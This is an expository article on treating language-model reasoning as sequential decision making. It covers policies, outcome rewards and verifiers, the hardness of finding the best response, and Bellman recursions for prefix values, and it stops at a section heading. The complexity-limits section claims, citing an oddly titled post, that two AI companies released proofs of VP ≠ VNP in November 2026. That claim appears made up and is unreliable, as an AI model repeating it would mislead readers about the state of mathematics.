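# LLM reasoning as sequential decision making: policies, outcome rewards and the Bellman equation for decoding

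## Language models as policies and finished answers as rewarded outcomes

In sequential decision making, each step changes which steps are possible next, and the payoff may come only at the end. Chess is the usual example. Researchers now describe the reasoning of large language models in the same terms. A language model writes its answer to a mathematics problem one small piece of text at a time, and a checker scores the answer once it is complete. Each piece affects how hard it is to reach a correct answer. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) frames reasoning as a search for a response with a high reward. This framing also connects language models to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards.

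### Writing one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder (the program that runs the model) picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. This loop runs until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*). In reasoning tasks, the same loop produces both the working and the final solution.

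The probability of a whole response y with T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1…y_{T−1}) = ∏ π(y_t | x, y_1…y_{t−1})

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Any particular long response is very improbable, even when each of its tokens was likely. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of less than 3 in 100,000.

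In reinforcement learning, π denotes a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A language model fits this definition even before anyone trains it on a reward.

A list of probabilities is not yet a text, and the decoder needs a rule for picking from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The network gives each token v a raw score z_v, and the decoder turns the scores into probabilities like this, where s is the text so far:

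π(v | s) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature τ = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at τ = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature changes only how freely the decoder explores the distribution, not what the model has learned. In decision-making terms, however, the same network at two temperatures is two different policies, which can earn quite different rewards.

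Greedy decoding is a risky choice for small reasoning models, even when a problem has a single right answer. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 61.7% of a set of test problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which solved 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% at the higher temperature. With greedy decoding, such models easily fall into loops or reach the length limit before giving an answer. Model providers therefore recommend temperatures between about 0.6 and 1, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes.

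Greedy decoding seems to hurt stronger models less. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests writing code that builds three-dimensional objects, found that temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 gave statistically indistinguishable quality for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, while a temperature of 2 was worst everywhere. One benchmark and one model family are too little evidence to conclude that the greedy penalty has disappeared, and the smaller Flash Lite still used about 63,000 thinking tokens per task at temperature 0 when building objects from text descriptions.

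### Scoring the finished answer

The outcome reward R(x, y) is a single number for the complete response, often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A verifier is whatever supplies this number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic, learned and hybrid types. A hybrid might run a program's tests and then use a learned judge to assess the program's style.

Symbolic verifiers are ordinary programs. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference. For a coding task it runs unit tests, and for a formal proof it runs a proof checker, which tests every step. Checking only the final answer is much less thorough because it ignores the working.

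Even with a reliable verifier, a model may produce very little that earns a reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the reward came from the verifier of Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that a program meets its specification. Before training, the model's average reward on held-out tasks was 0.022, so almost nothing it wrote earned a reward. Training raised the average to 0.539 at the last checkpoint.

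Checking an answer against a reference can also be difficult. A program can recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, but two correct formulas may look nothing alike, so some developers use a language model for the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) describes several such verifiers, fine-tuned to judge whether an answer matches the reference. The benefit depends on the problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports experiments that trained one 4-billion-parameter model with three different verifiers, one rule-based and two model-based. On the DeepScaleR dataset, the choice of verifier made little difference, with average scores between 28.67 and 30.45. On a collection whose answers are harder to check, a strong model-based verifier made a large difference.

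All of this assumes that somebody already has the answer, or a test for it. When nobody does, a learned outcome reward model has to estimate the reward. The classic recipe comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model for two passes on about 7,500 grade-school problems with solutions, had it write 100 new solutions to each problem, and marked each new solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. This gave them roughly 750,000 labelled examples without anyone having to read them. A second model, by default a copy of the first, then learned to predict the label. Its architecture gained only two parameters, which rescale and shift the score of one reserved token so that this score can serve as the estimated probability of correctness.

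Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier to predict after every token whether the solution was correct, while continuing to train it on next-token prediction. Predicting after every token is harder and noisier than judging only the finished solution. The verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up ahead of a version that judged only finished solutions, which soon overfitted. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier choosing among 100 solutions, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers acknowledged a flaw in the labels, which count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Later papers, including *V-STaR* (2024), call this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM.

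Many current reward models learn from comparisons between responses. Skywork Reward, an example in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), trains on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a response with score r beats one with score r′ is exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r′)). Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. Nemotron Reward instead predicts separate attributes, such as correctness and verbosity.

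Other reward models generate text before they score an answer. Generative verifiers, as *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes them, produce an explicit rationale along with the judgment, although the judgment is usually still a coarse yes or no. When a language model acts as the judge, the score may simply be the next token it generates, a whole number on a fixed scale, which is how *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) characterises the conventional approach. Developers can also train the judge by reinforcement learning. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), the verifier receives +1 when its verdict matches the truth and −1 when it doesn't. The label is much the same as in 2021, but the verifier now does some reasoning before it gives a verdict. All of these models can make mistakes, and a search that relies heavily on one can end up exploiting them.

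### The decision process, item by item

The standard mathematical form for a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. The token-level version has these parts:

| Part | For a language model |
|---|---|
| State s_t | The prompt and all tokens so far: (x, y_1…y_{t−1}) |
| Action a_t | The next token, y_t |
| Transition | Append the token: s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t) |
| Policy | The model's next-token distribution |
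| Reward | R(x, y) at the last step, 0 at every other step |
| End | An end-of-sequence token, or the length limit |
| Discount | None (γ = 1) |

"Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with a sentence about a quick brown fox. The whole prefix qualifies as a state because it includes every token so far, whereas the token "brown" alone omits the words before it. When a process has a step limit, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain, and *ShiQ* (2025) points out that the state here already contains that information.

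Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, which keeps the total finite in a process that never ends. Responses do end, so they don't need the discount, and Yang and colleagues find that nearly everyone sets γ = 1. Discounting would also give the model a strong incentive to be brief. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 100 tokens would be worth about 0.37 at the start, and a correct answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.00004.

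The limit on response length can change results. In *Beyond Sharpening*, reward training with GRPO, a widely used method, improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 1.0 to 5.5 points when unfinished responses were graded as they stood. When the evaluation forced an answer at the limit, the difference from the model before GRPO training shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points. It seems that much of what the model learned from GRPO was to finish within the limit.

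### Certain transitions and a tree of prefixes

When a language model picks a token, that token is always added to the end of its text, whereas a robot that tries to grip a cup may drop it. The transition is therefore certain, and all the randomness comes from the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this as one reason why the decision-process description of token generation is exact and not a loose analogy. The certainty also makes experiments easy to run, because anyone can keep the first half of a response and sample new endings from that point as often as they like. The training method in *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) relies on this.

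Each step only adds a token, so the states form a tree and a response never returns to an earlier state. The prompt is the root, each longer prefix has exactly one parent, and each complete response is a leaf. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) treats the language model as a probability distribution over this tree, with helpful answers, refusals and gibberish on different branches. In chess, two orders of moves can reach the same position, and whatever a player knows about that position applies to both. But when a language model writes two derivations that reach the same equation in slightly different words, they remain separate states, and anything learned about one carries over to the other only if a neural network generalises between them.

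Both properties come from a modelling choice, and some systems depart from it. Yang and colleagues describe methods that replace old text with a summary or erase intermediate steps, so different histories can lead to the same state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) is part of a line of work toward more compact states of this kind. When a model calls a tool such as a search engine, the next state includes a block of outside text, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) stresses, and the model cannot predict that text with certainty. The histories still form a tree because text is only added, but the model no longer determines every branch.

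### The whole response as a single action

We can describe the same situation more simply as a contextual bandit. The prompt x is the context, the entire response y is a single action, and R(x, y) is the immediate reward. The episode ends after that one action. The name comes from slot machines, with each possible response corresponding to an arm to pull.

The bandit and the token-level process have the same objective, and the proof is short. In the token-level process, the probability of a particular path is the product of the policy's token probabilities and the transition probabilities. Every transition has probability 1, so what remains is ∏ π(y_t | x, y_1…y_{t−1}), which is π(y | x). The rewards along the path add up to 0 + 0 + … + R(x, y). The expected total is therefore

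Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y),

which is also the bandit's expected payoff. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the equality for prompts drawn from any distribution. (In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) the token-level objective is only an approximation to the whole-response one. That is a different token-level objective, a surrogate for training on responses that a slightly different policy wrote.)

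If the objectives are equal, describing generation in terms of states and actions may add nothing. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make roughly this argument. They contend that when the state is the prefix and training spreads a single reward evenly over all tokens, the decision process reduces to a bandit problem in which each complete response is an arm. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics and a number puzzle called Countdown, a simpler method performed comparably to GRPO. The method samples responses, sorts them into right and wrong with a verifier, and fine-tunes on the result.

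The argument works well against that style of training but less well against the token-level process itself, because the even spread of reward comes from the training algorithm and the process doesn't require it. The bandit view is also not always a mistake. *SPPO* (2026) adopts it deliberately, on the grounds that splitting one final verdict into thousands of token-level signals mostly produces noise. The method then only needs to estimate how solvable each prompt is.

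The bandit view cannot represent a half-written answer. If a derivation is sound for 40 lines and then drops a minus sign, the bandit view records only one arm with reward 0. The token-level view includes the specific prefix after which a correct ending became much less likely, so researchers can ask how much each prefix is worth, a question the Bellman equation makes precise. Spreading the reward evenly across tokens discards this information. In a correct derivation of 3,000 tokens, "Let" and "=" receive exactly as much credit as the step that settled the argument, a problem that *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes. Prefix values matter even more while the model is still writing. A decoder that can judge prefixes can abandon a bad line of reasoning at line 41 and try another from line 40, whereas the bandit view provides no feedback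 until the response is finished.

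## Why the best answer cannot be found by checking every answer

If an outcome reward scores every response, then finding the best answer to a prompt is a search problem that fits on one line:

y* = argmax_y R(x, y)

Here argmax means the response y with the largest reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, any correct response will do. Wang and colleagues call it intractable to score every possible response and keep a winner, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions gives 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 responses, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

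Almost all of those responses are gibberish, so a fairer count includes only what a model might plausibly write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the effective number of plausible next tokens, or branching factor. It equals exp(H), where H is the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) per token. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. On science and mathematics exam questions, six Llama-based models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35, so most tokens were nearly determined by the text before them. Even with a branching factor of 1.23, there would be about 1.23^1,000, or 10^90, plausible responses of 1,000 tokens.

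Even a very large search can be easy if each token contributes to the reward independently of the others. A program could then pick the best token separately at each of the 1,000 positions and find the best of the 10^5,000 responses with about 10^8 comparisons. Real rewards depend on how the tokens fit together, so a shortcut is much less likely to exist.

### A logic puzzle inside a language model

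The standard example of a hard search is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that make the whole formula true. Here is a small one:

(v1 or v2) and (not v1 or v3) and (not v2 or not v3)

Two of the eight assignments work. One makes only v2 true, and the other makes v1 and v3 true. Checking an assignment is quick, but m variables have 2^m assignments, and no known method avoids exponential time on every formula. SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

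Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding a language model's most probable complete response is NP-hard too. They turn any formula into a tiny language model with five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers and an end marker. For the formula above, the model works like this:

1. It writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The bits encode a random truth assignment, and each of the eight assignments has probability 1/8.
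2. It checks the assignment against the formula.
3. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the response immediately, with probability 1. The complete response therefore still has probability 1/8.
4. If the assignment fails, the model adds one of the two fillers, with probability 1/2 each, and then ends. Each of these longer responses has probability 1/16.

The most probable responses are 010 and 101, the two solutions. With m variables, a solution has probability 2^−m and every other response has half that. If the formula has no solution, every response has the lower probability. A program that could always find the most probable response would therefore solve SAT, because that response ends right after the m bits exactly when the formula has a solution. The difficulty is all in the search, since each step of the model takes little computation, at most evaluating the formula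 on one assignment. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because the two bits are equally likely at each of the first m steps.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had proved a similar result for recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. Finding the most probable string of limited length is NP-complete, and no fast algorithm can approximate it arbitrarily closely unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a fast algorithm (P = NP). With no limit on length, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves it in every case.

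These results concern the most probable response, which may not have the highest reward. The argument for rewards is simpler. The prompt contains the formula, and the reward is 1 if the response is a satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise. Finding a response with reward 1 then means solving SAT, even if the model just writes m uniformly random bits.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) give a proof of this kind in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They use the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose weights that add up to a target. With weights 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 18, the only correct response is 0101, which selects 5 and 13. The verifier only has to add up the selected weights, yet finding a correct response is NP-hard in general.

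### The chance of success is also hard to compute

A decoder could avoid most of the search if it had, for each prefix, the probability that the model would reach a correct answer from there. In the three-variable example, setting each variable by a fair coin flip has a 1/4 chance of success at the start. The chance is 1/2 after the prefix 01 and 0 after 00, so the decoder could drop the 00 branch without exploring it.

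Computing these chances exactly means counting solutions. If a formula with m variables has k solutions, random bits satisfy it with probability k / 2^m, so multiplying that probability by 2^m gives k. Counting the solutions of a formula is #P-hard. The class #P contains the counting versions of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Pachet and Roy prove #P-hardness for computing the probability that their model's response has exactly m + 1 tokens, which is also k / 2^m. The same argument applies to a partly written response, because fixing the first few bits leaves a smaller formula over the remaining variables.

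Sampling some endings from a prefix gives a usable estimate of its chance of success, though not an exact value, when that chance is around 30%. But if a formula has 100 variables and one solution, the chance is 2^−100, or about 8 in 10^31. Any realistic number of samples would almost certainly all fail, just as they would from a prefix that has no correct ending.

Even a yes-or-no judgment on each prefix would be enough to find a solution. Botta and colleagues consider an ideal process verifier, which reports whether a prefix can still lead to a correct response. A decoder could use it to try each possible next token and keep one that passes, so a response of D tokens would need at most D times the vocabulary size in checks. For SAT, that comes to 2m checks, so a fast verifier would give a fast algorithm for SAT.

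Everyday requests can have the same structure. To write a line of exactly twelve syllables while staying faithful to the model's own probabilities, a decoder needs to know, at each word, the total probability of the endings that bring the line to twelve. Practical systems approximate this probability, and Pachet and Roy note that this is consistent with a familiar failure in which a model misses the requested form by one syllable.

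### The limits of the hardness results

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Researchers have considered its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of it (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

One of Botta and colleagues' results needs no such assumption. They consider a model that an algorithm can query but not inspect. The model generates D − 1 random bits and then a final bit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where the final bit makes the number even. The algorithm must produce a response with an even number of ones that this model could generate. Querying any prefix other than the secret one only rules out that prefix, so any algorithm needs on the order of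 2^(D−1) queries.

Both kinds of result describe the worst case. They show that no method is fast on every instance (for the NP-hard problems, if P ≠ NP), but they are a poor guide to how hard a typical homework problem is, because such problems aren't designed to defeat a search. SAT solvers handle many large industrial formulas for similar reasons.

Another limit of Pachet and Roy's theorem, which they acknowledge, is that the model is part of the input. Their construction builds a new model for every formula, whereas a deployed model stays the same from one prompt to the next. The reward version avoids this limit by putting the formula in the prompt, so it needs only one fixed model and one fixed checker.

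Fixed models can also carry out very general computations. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) presents a system prompt with which a Llama 4 model correctly executed all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any computer program. This suggests that, in the probability version as well, we could put a formula in the prompt instead of the model's weights. The result doesn't prove that decoding Llama 4 is NP-hard, because the simulation is deterministic and Pachet and Roy's construction needs exact coin flips.

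### Why dynamic programming fails on prefixes

Some sequence models have just as many possible outputs and are still easy to search. Suppose that the probability of the next token depended only on the current token. The Viterbi algorithm could then find the most probable response of a given length. It moves from left to right and stores, for each token v, the probability of the best path so far that ends in v:

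best_{t+1}(v) = max_u best_t(u) × P(v | u)

It discards every other path that ends in v. This is safe because all paths that end in v have the same possible continuations, with the same probabilities, so a lower-scoring path stays lower-scoring when the same tokens are added to each. This is dynamic programming, which solves each smaller problem once and reuses the result. For V tokens and K positions, the algorithm takes about K × V² steps. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, that is 10^13 steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in hours.

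A large language model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix. Two prefixes that end in the same token can have very different continuations, so the algorithm cannot safely discard either one. Its table would need an entry for every prefix, making it as large as the tree of responses. The recursion is still correct, but it no longer saves computation. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of operations needed for a related problem, finding the probability of a given token K steps ahead. With a vocabulary of V tokens, an exact answer takes on the order of K × V² operations for a Markov chain and V^(K−1) for a neural model.

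The reward must also allow different prefixes to be merged into one state. In the knapsack example, the prefixes 110 and 001 both reach a total of 8 after three tokens, so the same endings succeed from both. A program can therefore treat them as one state and store only the position and the running total. When the weights are small, there are few possible totals, and dynamic programming solves the problem quickly. In the hard instances, the weights are so large that different prefixes rarely reach the same total.

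Finding the best string can be hard even when a model has finitely many states. Chen and colleagues point out that when the states are hidden and several paths can produce the same string, finding the best string is NP-complete, even though finding the best path is easy.

### Agents whose states do recur

Dynamic programming becomes possible again if a decision depends on only a few facts about the text. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, use this in what they call Bellman language models. They test these mainly on the telecom part of τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers fix their phones. The agent words its replies differently each time, but it chooses from a short list of moves, such as checking airplane mode or looking up the account. In 1,721 training conversations, Vatsa and Eiers counted 18,254 distinct agent messages but only 69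 decision states, and the last 179 conversations added no new states.

A state records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that blocks a fix, and the next check to make. Simple rules read each conversation into such a state. The method then estimates the probability of each outcome by counting, assigns a cost to each move, and computes the policy with the lowest expected cost. A controller carries out that policy and calls the language model only when the state doesn't determine what to send. These are the results on the last of three main test sets, which had 114 tasks:

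| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 33 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with the controller | 109 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 110 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the controller | 112 | 0.25 |

Better planning explains little of the telecom gain. On another set of 114 tasks, Qwen with the controller solved 102 when the checks followed the computed order, 103 when they followed the order in the benchmark's own guide, and 97 when they were in random order. Qwen alone solved 31. The controller helped mainly because it made every relevant check and did not hand the customer to a human too early.

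InventoryBench, a benchmark about ordering stock under uncertain demand, gives better evidence that solving the decision process helps. The computed policy scored 0.625 on it without calling a language model, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. About half of its gain over a standard ordering rule came from better forecasts and the rest from better decisions. However, Vatsa and Eiers looked at results on the whole benchmark while developing the forecasts.

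Any such solution is optimal only for the chosen states and the estimated probabilities. Vatsa and Eiers show that if the conversations merged into one state differ by at most ε in the true cost of each move, choosing by a weighted average of those costs loses at most 2ε per decision. Merging is much harder when the work consists of writing. On issues from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the state determined only 15 to 22% of a coding agent's turns. The best version of the controller solved 19 of 63 attempts and the agent alone solved 14, but the difference was not statistically significant. A mathematical derivation is closer to the SymPy case, because almost every line is new.

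### Why a good base model makes search feasible

A search that starts from a trained language model does not treat all 10^5,000 responses alike. Let p be the total probability that the base model gives to correct responses, and let E be the expected number of samples until the first correct one. The first sample always costs one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the search is back where it started:

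E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p

If each sampled response has probability p of being correct, finding a correct one takes 1/p samples on average, provided that a verifier can recognize it. When p is 0.05, that is 20 samples. The formula doesn't include the vocabulary size or the length of the response. A program that picked 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 10^5,000 samples on average if only one response were correct.

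The probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses. Any one derivation of 1,000 tokens may be extremely improbable, but a model can word a sound argument in an enormous number of ways, so p can be much larger than the probability of any single response.

Levin tree search, from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), has a comparable guarantee for a single target. It explores prefixes in increasing order of depth divided by probability, and reaches a target of depth d and probability π after at most d/π expansions. If each branch is one token, the bound for a 1,000-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.99 is about 23 million expansions. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies this method to language models with whole reasoning steps as the branches, which makes the tree shallower.

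An average success rate can lead us to underestimate how many samples search needs. Suppose that p, the probability that a sample is correct, is 0.5 on half of the problems and 0.001 on the other half. The average success rate is about 25%, from which we might expect to need four samples per problem, but the true average is 501 because the hard problems need 1,000 each. Search can need many samples even when the branching factor is low, since a model can concentrate its probability on a wrong answer. A better algorithm can only partly make up for a base model that gives good responses very little probability. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a worst-case lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm in its framework must draw. The bound rises as the probability of good responses falls, up to a limit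 set by the penalty for moving away from the base model.

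## The Q-function and the Bellman equation for the next token

The number of samples a search needs depends on p, the chance that the base model answers the prompt correctly. The model also has some chance of finishing any partial answer, or prefix, correctly. The Bellman equation relates the chance at one prefix to the chances one token later.

### The value of a prefix and of a token

The value of a prefix s under a policy π is the expected outcome reward when π writes the rest:

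V^π(s) = Σ_y π(y | s) R(x, y)

The sum runs over all complete responses y that begin with s, and π(y | s) is the probability that π continues s to y. The value of a complete response is its reward, because there is nothing left to write.

The Q-function gives a number to a token instead of a prefix. Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward if the decoder adds token a to prefix s and π writes everything after it. Because transitions are certain, this always leads to the same longer prefix, which we can write as sa, so the Q-value of a token is just the value of that prefix:

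Q^π(s, a) = V^π(sa)

When the reward is 0 or 1, both quantities are probabilities of success, because the expected reward is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure). Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023) prove this in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* for a reward from a classifier that checks whether a response is attributable to a given piece of evidence. At the prompt, V^π(x) is the p of the previous section.

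The value of a prefix depends on the policy as well as the text, as *V₀* (2026) argues. Its case study gives one problem about complex numbers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model. Both start with essentially the same correct derivation, since the opening steps are almost forced, but the outcomes diverge when the smaller model minimizes a trigonometric expression incorrectly. One pair of responses is too little to measure either model's value at that prefix, but the dependence on the policy follows from the definition of value, which includes π.

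Two common ways to estimate V^π(s) are to average the rewards of rollouts sampled from s and to train a network to predict the final reward R from the prefix. If v is the network's prediction at s, the expected squared error E[(v − R)²] has derivative 2(v − E[R]), which is zero exactly when v = V^π(s). With enough data, the network therefore learns the value under whichever policy generated the training responses, as *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained to predict correctness after every token estimated this value for their generator.

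### Two recursions

To get the recursion for V^π, we split every continuation into its first token a and the rest. By the chain rule, π(y | s) = π(a | s) × π(y | sa). Grouping the sum by first token gives

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_y π(y | sa) R(x, y) = Σ_a π(a | s) V^π(sa)

The inner sum is the definition of V^π(sa), which is also Q^π(s, a). The value of a prefix is therefore the average Q-value of its next tokens, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one. Applying this to the prefix sa turns it into a recursion for the Q-function:

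- Q^π(s, a) = R(x, y) if a completes the response y
- Q^π(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | sa) Q^π(sa, b) otherwise

Textbook versions also include a reward at each step and a discount, neither of which is needed here.

All of this describes how well a given policy does. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest reward among all complete responses that begin with s, and Q*(s, a) = V*(sa). *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) uses this definition for partial solutions to planning problems. V*(s) is more often defined as the highest value that any policy could achieve from s. The two definitions give the same number because a policy's value is an average of rewards, which cannot exceed the largest reward, and a policy that always writes the best ending achieves that reward.

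The best ending overall is the best ending after the best first token, so

V*(s) = max_a V*(sa) = max_a Q*(s, a)

and, unless a completes the response,

Q*(s, a) = max_b Q*(sa, b)

Compared with the recursions for V^π and Q^π, the only change is that a maximum replaces the average.

If response length is limited, each recursion has exactly one solution, which a program could find by working backward from the complete responses to the prompt. The equations define a good next token, but in practice there are too many prefixes to find it this way.

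### A worked tree

Suppose a model's responses are two tokens long. The first token is A, with probability 0.7, or B, with probability 0.3. The second is C, which completes a correct answer, or W, which completes a wrong one. The model writes C with probability 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B.

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 1 |
| AW | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 |
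| BC | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 1 |
| BW | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0 |

Greedy decoding writes A, then W, and fails every time. A perfect search for the most probable complete response would fail too, since that response is also AW.

Now we can work backwards. After A, the value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and after B it is 0.6. These are the Q-values of the two first tokens, so Q^π prefers B by a wide margin. The value of the prompt is the weighted average:

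V^π(x) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

Sampling whole responses from this model succeeds 25% of the time. Always starting with B and sampling the rest succeeds 60% of the time. Also choosing the second token by its Q-value produces BC, which always succeeds.

The optimal Q-function gives both first tokens the same value, Q*(x, A) = Q*(x, B) = 1, because a correct answer can begin with either one. B is the better choice for this model only because the model is more likely to reach a correct answer after B than after A.

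### Improving a policy with its own values

In this tree, choosing tokens by Q^π led to a better policy, and it can never lead to a worse one. This isn't obvious, because Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward if the old policy π generates the remaining tokens, and the new policy will generate them differently.

The policy improvement theorem covers this case. Let π′ be a policy whose choices are, by the old Q-values, at least as good on average as those of π. That is, for every prefix s,

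Σ_a π′(a | s) Q^π(s, a) ≥ V^π(s)

Then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every prefix s.

The proof goes backwards through the tree. For a complete response, both values equal the reward, so the claim holds. Now take a prefix s and suppose that the claim already holds for every prefix one token longer. Then

V^π′(s) = Σ_a π′(a | s) V^π′(sa) ≥ Σ_a π′(a | s) V^π(sa) = Σ_a π′(a | s) Q^π(s, a) ≥ V^π(s)

The steps use, in order, the recursion for π′, the claim for longer prefixes, the identity between Q^π(s, a) and V^π(sa), and the condition on π′. We repeat the argument for shorter prefixes until we reach the prompt.

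A policy that always picks the token with the highest Q^π meets the condition, because the maximum of a set of values is never below their weighted average. If switching to this policy doesn't raise the value of any prefix, then V^π(s) = max_a V^π(sa) for every prefix s. This is the recursion for V*, so π was already optimal.

One round of improvement may not be enough. Suppose that the verifier now gives BC a reward of 0.8, perhaps because the answer is right but a justification is missing. The Q-value of B under the base model falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is still far above 0.1 for A. The best possible response, however, is now AC, so Q*(x, A) = 1 and Q*(x, B) = 0.8. The Q-functions of the base model and of the optimal policy disagree about the first token. These are the values over two rounds of improvement:

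| Policy | What it writes | V(x) | Q(x, A) | Q(x, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Random, as in the tree | 0.214 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| After round 1 | B, then C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| After round 2 | A, then C | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Round 1 picks B, but it also changes what the policy would write after A, from mostly W to always C. This raises the Q-value of A from 0.1 to 1, so round 2 switches to A, and a third round would change nothing.

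In general, the number of rounds needed is at most the length limit. After one round, the policy is optimal wherever only one token remains. Its Q-values are therefore exact wherever at most two tokens remain, so the second round makes the policy optimal there too. The same argument extends back to the prompt.

The theorem assumes an improvement at every prefix, including those that the new policy never visits. After round 1 the policy never writes A. If round 1 had left the behavior after A unchanged, the Q-value of A would have stayed at 0.1, and the process would have been stuck at B with a reward of 0.8. A method that learns only from responses it samples can get stuck in the same way if it stops sampling A too early.

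### When one round is enough

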